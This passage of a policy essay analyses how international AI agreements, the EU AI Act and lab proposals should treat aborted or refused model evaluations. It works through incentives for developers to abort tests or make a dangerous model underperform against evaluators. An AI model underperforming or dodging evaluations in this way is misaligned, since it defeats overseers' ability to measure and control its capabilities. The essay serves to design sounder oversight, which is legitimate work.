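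Once a test has started, a developer with a dangerous model can also make the model underperform. Suppose evaluators catch 45% of developers that do this, and those caught lose 2F. The average loss from underperformance is then 0.9F. If aborts aren't penalized, stopping the test means losing 0.83F, so a developer whose model is failing stops. If every abort counts as a failure, stopping means losing F, so the developer makes the model underperform instead.

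The rule would then have prevented every deliberate abort but made the results less reliable. Of the 19 failing models whose tests did not crash, about 10 would have received a false pass, so about one in eight published passes would have been wrong. When a test is aborted, outsiders at least know that they have no result. An agreement should therefore penalise aborts heavily only if its evaluators are good at detecting underperformance, or if the penalty for being caught underperforming is even higher. With a 45% detection rate, that penalty would have to exceed 2.2F.

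### Secrets and powerful states

An honest developer may stop a test because it has learned that continuing would put its secrets at risk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A company that discovers such a weakness during an enclave test has a good reason to leave, and a rule that treats its exit as a failed test would pressure it to continue and risk exposing its model's weights.

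A recent assessment of Anthropic shows how an evaluator can accommodate secrecy without ignoring it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

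METR had seen the evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the cut material. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they know that it exists and that an outsider weighed it. This is much better than an abort, after which nobody outside the company has seen any of the evidence.

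A developer that wants to leave a joint test over secrecy could similarly offer to let a neutral evaluator finish the test and publish only the score. If it won't do that either, secrecy becomes a less convincing explanation for leaving.

Governments are harder to deter, because there may be nobody to impose R. If a state stops a test, its rival can always stop cooperating in return, but that only matters to a state that values the cooperation. If the cooperation is worth 0.3F, the figures in the table imply that 44% of states failing the test would still stop it. Russia lost even less by ending inspections under New START.

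### What a draft AI treaty does about refusal

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty, which would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

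Under Article X, a member suspected of dangerous AI work must give inspectors access to the site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. This deadline is far shorter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's. Until inspectors get access, officials may search people as well as vehicles leaving the site.

The decision to inspect, however, requires consensus in an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres without ever refusing one. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty gives the accused state no such veto. Their procedure would work against every country except the United States and China, which they consider the centres of frontier AI development. Even in other countries, the inspected state has to approve the inspectors.

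Article X sets no consequence for a state that keeps the inspectors out after 24 hours. The articles on disputes and on enforcement don't mention refusal either. The Council could treat a refusal as a violation and demand more monitoring, the surrender of chips, or sanctions. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

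Any member may also take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The draft leaves open whether refusing an inspection would count as such evidence, which is dangerous because the answer could start a war.

The draft's presumptions concern other facts. Under Article II, AI development that is unauthorised and exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This settles only the developer's purpose, which is often the hardest thing to prove. Someone must still find the development, so a state that successfully hides a training run by keeping inspectors out never triggers the presumption.

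Another presumption, in Article V, counts broken or surplus chips as working until officials have certified their destruction. Members also may not destroy chips without oversight. A state that knows from the start that it will get no credit for unwitnessed destruction will invite witnesses. A similar rule would have spared Iraq from having to prove that it had secretly destroyed its weapons.

Other provisions in the draft withhold a benefit from a state that won't cooperate, without anyone having to decide whether the state is guilty of a violation. If a member doesn't give officials enough access to the data for a training run, they may deny permission for the run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts, so a failure to answer blocks it just as a refusal would. Chip production stops at any plant that officials cannot monitor.

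The draft treaty lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice, four times as long as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. During that year, the state must place all its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment under approved control or make them permanently unusable. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

A government that leaves to build superintelligence is unlikely to ship its chips abroad first. The duty to do so is still useful, because a state that kept its chips would be clearly violating the agreement while still a member. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty. They mention stronger options, such as off-switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries. These would work like the deposit between companies,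 since each side would hand over something valuable before it had a reason to leave.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the research organisation RAND, addresses the meaning of non-cooperation more directly. It notes that an agreement could presume a substantive violation from non-cooperation, "as in nuclear non-proliferation", or define it as a procedural breach. The nuclear comparison goes too far, because the IAEA's Board can find non-compliance without presuming a diversion to weapons.

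Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then seek more intrusive access. In extreme cases, it could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Finally, it could impose part of the penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. For a party that cares only about averages, an 80% chance of paying F deters as well as a guaranteed penalty of 0.8F. But between governments that distrust each other, a lottery would probably be harder to defend than a fixed sum.

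### What European law and public ratings do

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may already evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check compliance if the developer's documents aren't enough. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for not providing access.

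Denying access and breaking the Act's rules on these models carry the same maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million either way. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

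The two choices have different consequences for a developer even though the maximum fines are equal. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. A developer that blocks the evaluation prevents the Commission from acting on that ground. But the Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and that threat could matter more than the fine. Under the Act, denying access does not create a presumption that the model is dangerous.

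Those who publish ratings of AI companies also have to decide how to treat a company that doesn't answer their questions, though their ratings have no legal force. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which experts grade companies on published material and on answers to a questionnaire. In the 2025 editions, engaging with the questionnaire was one item among many, and the experts graded companies that didn't answer mostly on the public record. A company with bad answers therefore lost little by withholding them, but a company that had good unpublished practices and didn't answer missed the chance to get credit for them.

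The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index gives no point for an item that a company has not disclosed. That is fair because the index measures disclosure, but using the same method in a safety index would mean presuming noncompliance. For the May 2024 edition, the organisers asked 19 developers for reports and scored the 14 that supplied them. The average score was 58 out of 100, up from 37 for the ten companies in the first edition. Some of the companies had become more open, but the new average also left out those that had declined to take part.

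### Limits between laboratories

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence as a way to preserve human control. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026). This would need some rule about missing results. Downes, who writes about learning technology, thought the proposal amounted to no limits at all.

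Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which loss doesn't cover.

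If the companies agreed on a better measure, a company close to a limit would have the strongest reason to abort the measurement. The others would need to decide beforehand whether it could keep training without a result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such evaluators could often see who stopped a measurement and why, and they would make underperformance harder to hide. But a company could avoid an awkward finding by sending the evaluators away, unless an agreement penalised it for doing so.

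### Which rule to choose

A full presumption of noncompliance is the easiest rule to apply. Nobody has to prove intent, and a failing developer gains nothing by stopping.

But the presumption becomes less accurate as it deters more deliberate withdrawals, because more of the remaining aborts are accidental. When nobody stops on purpose, five tests in 100 still end in an abort, and in four of those five the model would have passed. Recording all five as failures would therefore be wrong in four cases. The penalty may be justified, but the agreement should define it as a penalty for not finishing, so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding about the model.

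A presumption against the party that stops also gives rivals a reason to sabotage tests. If a rival can secretly crash 10% of the tests that would otherwise finish, the average loss to a developer with a good model rises from 0.05F to 0.145F per test. A rerun helps only if the rival doesn't crash that too. The rule is therefore safest with a neutral host and a reliable record of who stopped the test.

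Having no automatic consequence avoids both problems. The parties can consider what the developer knew when it stopped, whether it had seen its score, and how it behaved afterwards. This approach suits exits during negotiations, when there is little to infer and a penalty would mostly discourage companies from starting to talk. It works poorly once a test is running, because a failing developer can stop and hope for a lenient judgement, and if the judges are its rivals, they are likely to treat even a real crash harshly.

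The third option is an unable-to-verify finding with loss of benefits. The developer may not use the model until a test finishes, but nobody declares that the model failed. If the right to use the model accounts for 90% of F, stopping can save a failing developer at most a tenth of F, and an extra fixed penalty of 0.08F would remove that gain. An honest developer whose test crashes loses only the time until the rerun. If the value comes from a year of use, a three-day delay loses less than 1% of it, which is an average loss of about 0.0004F per test at a 5% crash rate.

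This is the best rule between companies if the ban covers both sales and use inside the company. A developer that mainly wanted a model for its own research would lose little from a ban on selling it, and Anthropic reports that AI has begun to automate more of the work of building new AI. Outsiders can check internal use only with the kind of access that Anthropic plans to give its evaluators.

Between the United States and China, the same approach could fill the gap in the draft treaty. The treaty could require a state that keeps inspectors out of a data centre for more than 24 hours to switch it off until they get in. Scher and colleagues note that facilities with more than 10,000 advanced chips generally produce enough heat for satellites to detect. The other side could therefore check whether a large site had cooled down, without entering it or deciding what it contained. The rule would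 still need a way to start the 24 hours without the suspected state's consent.
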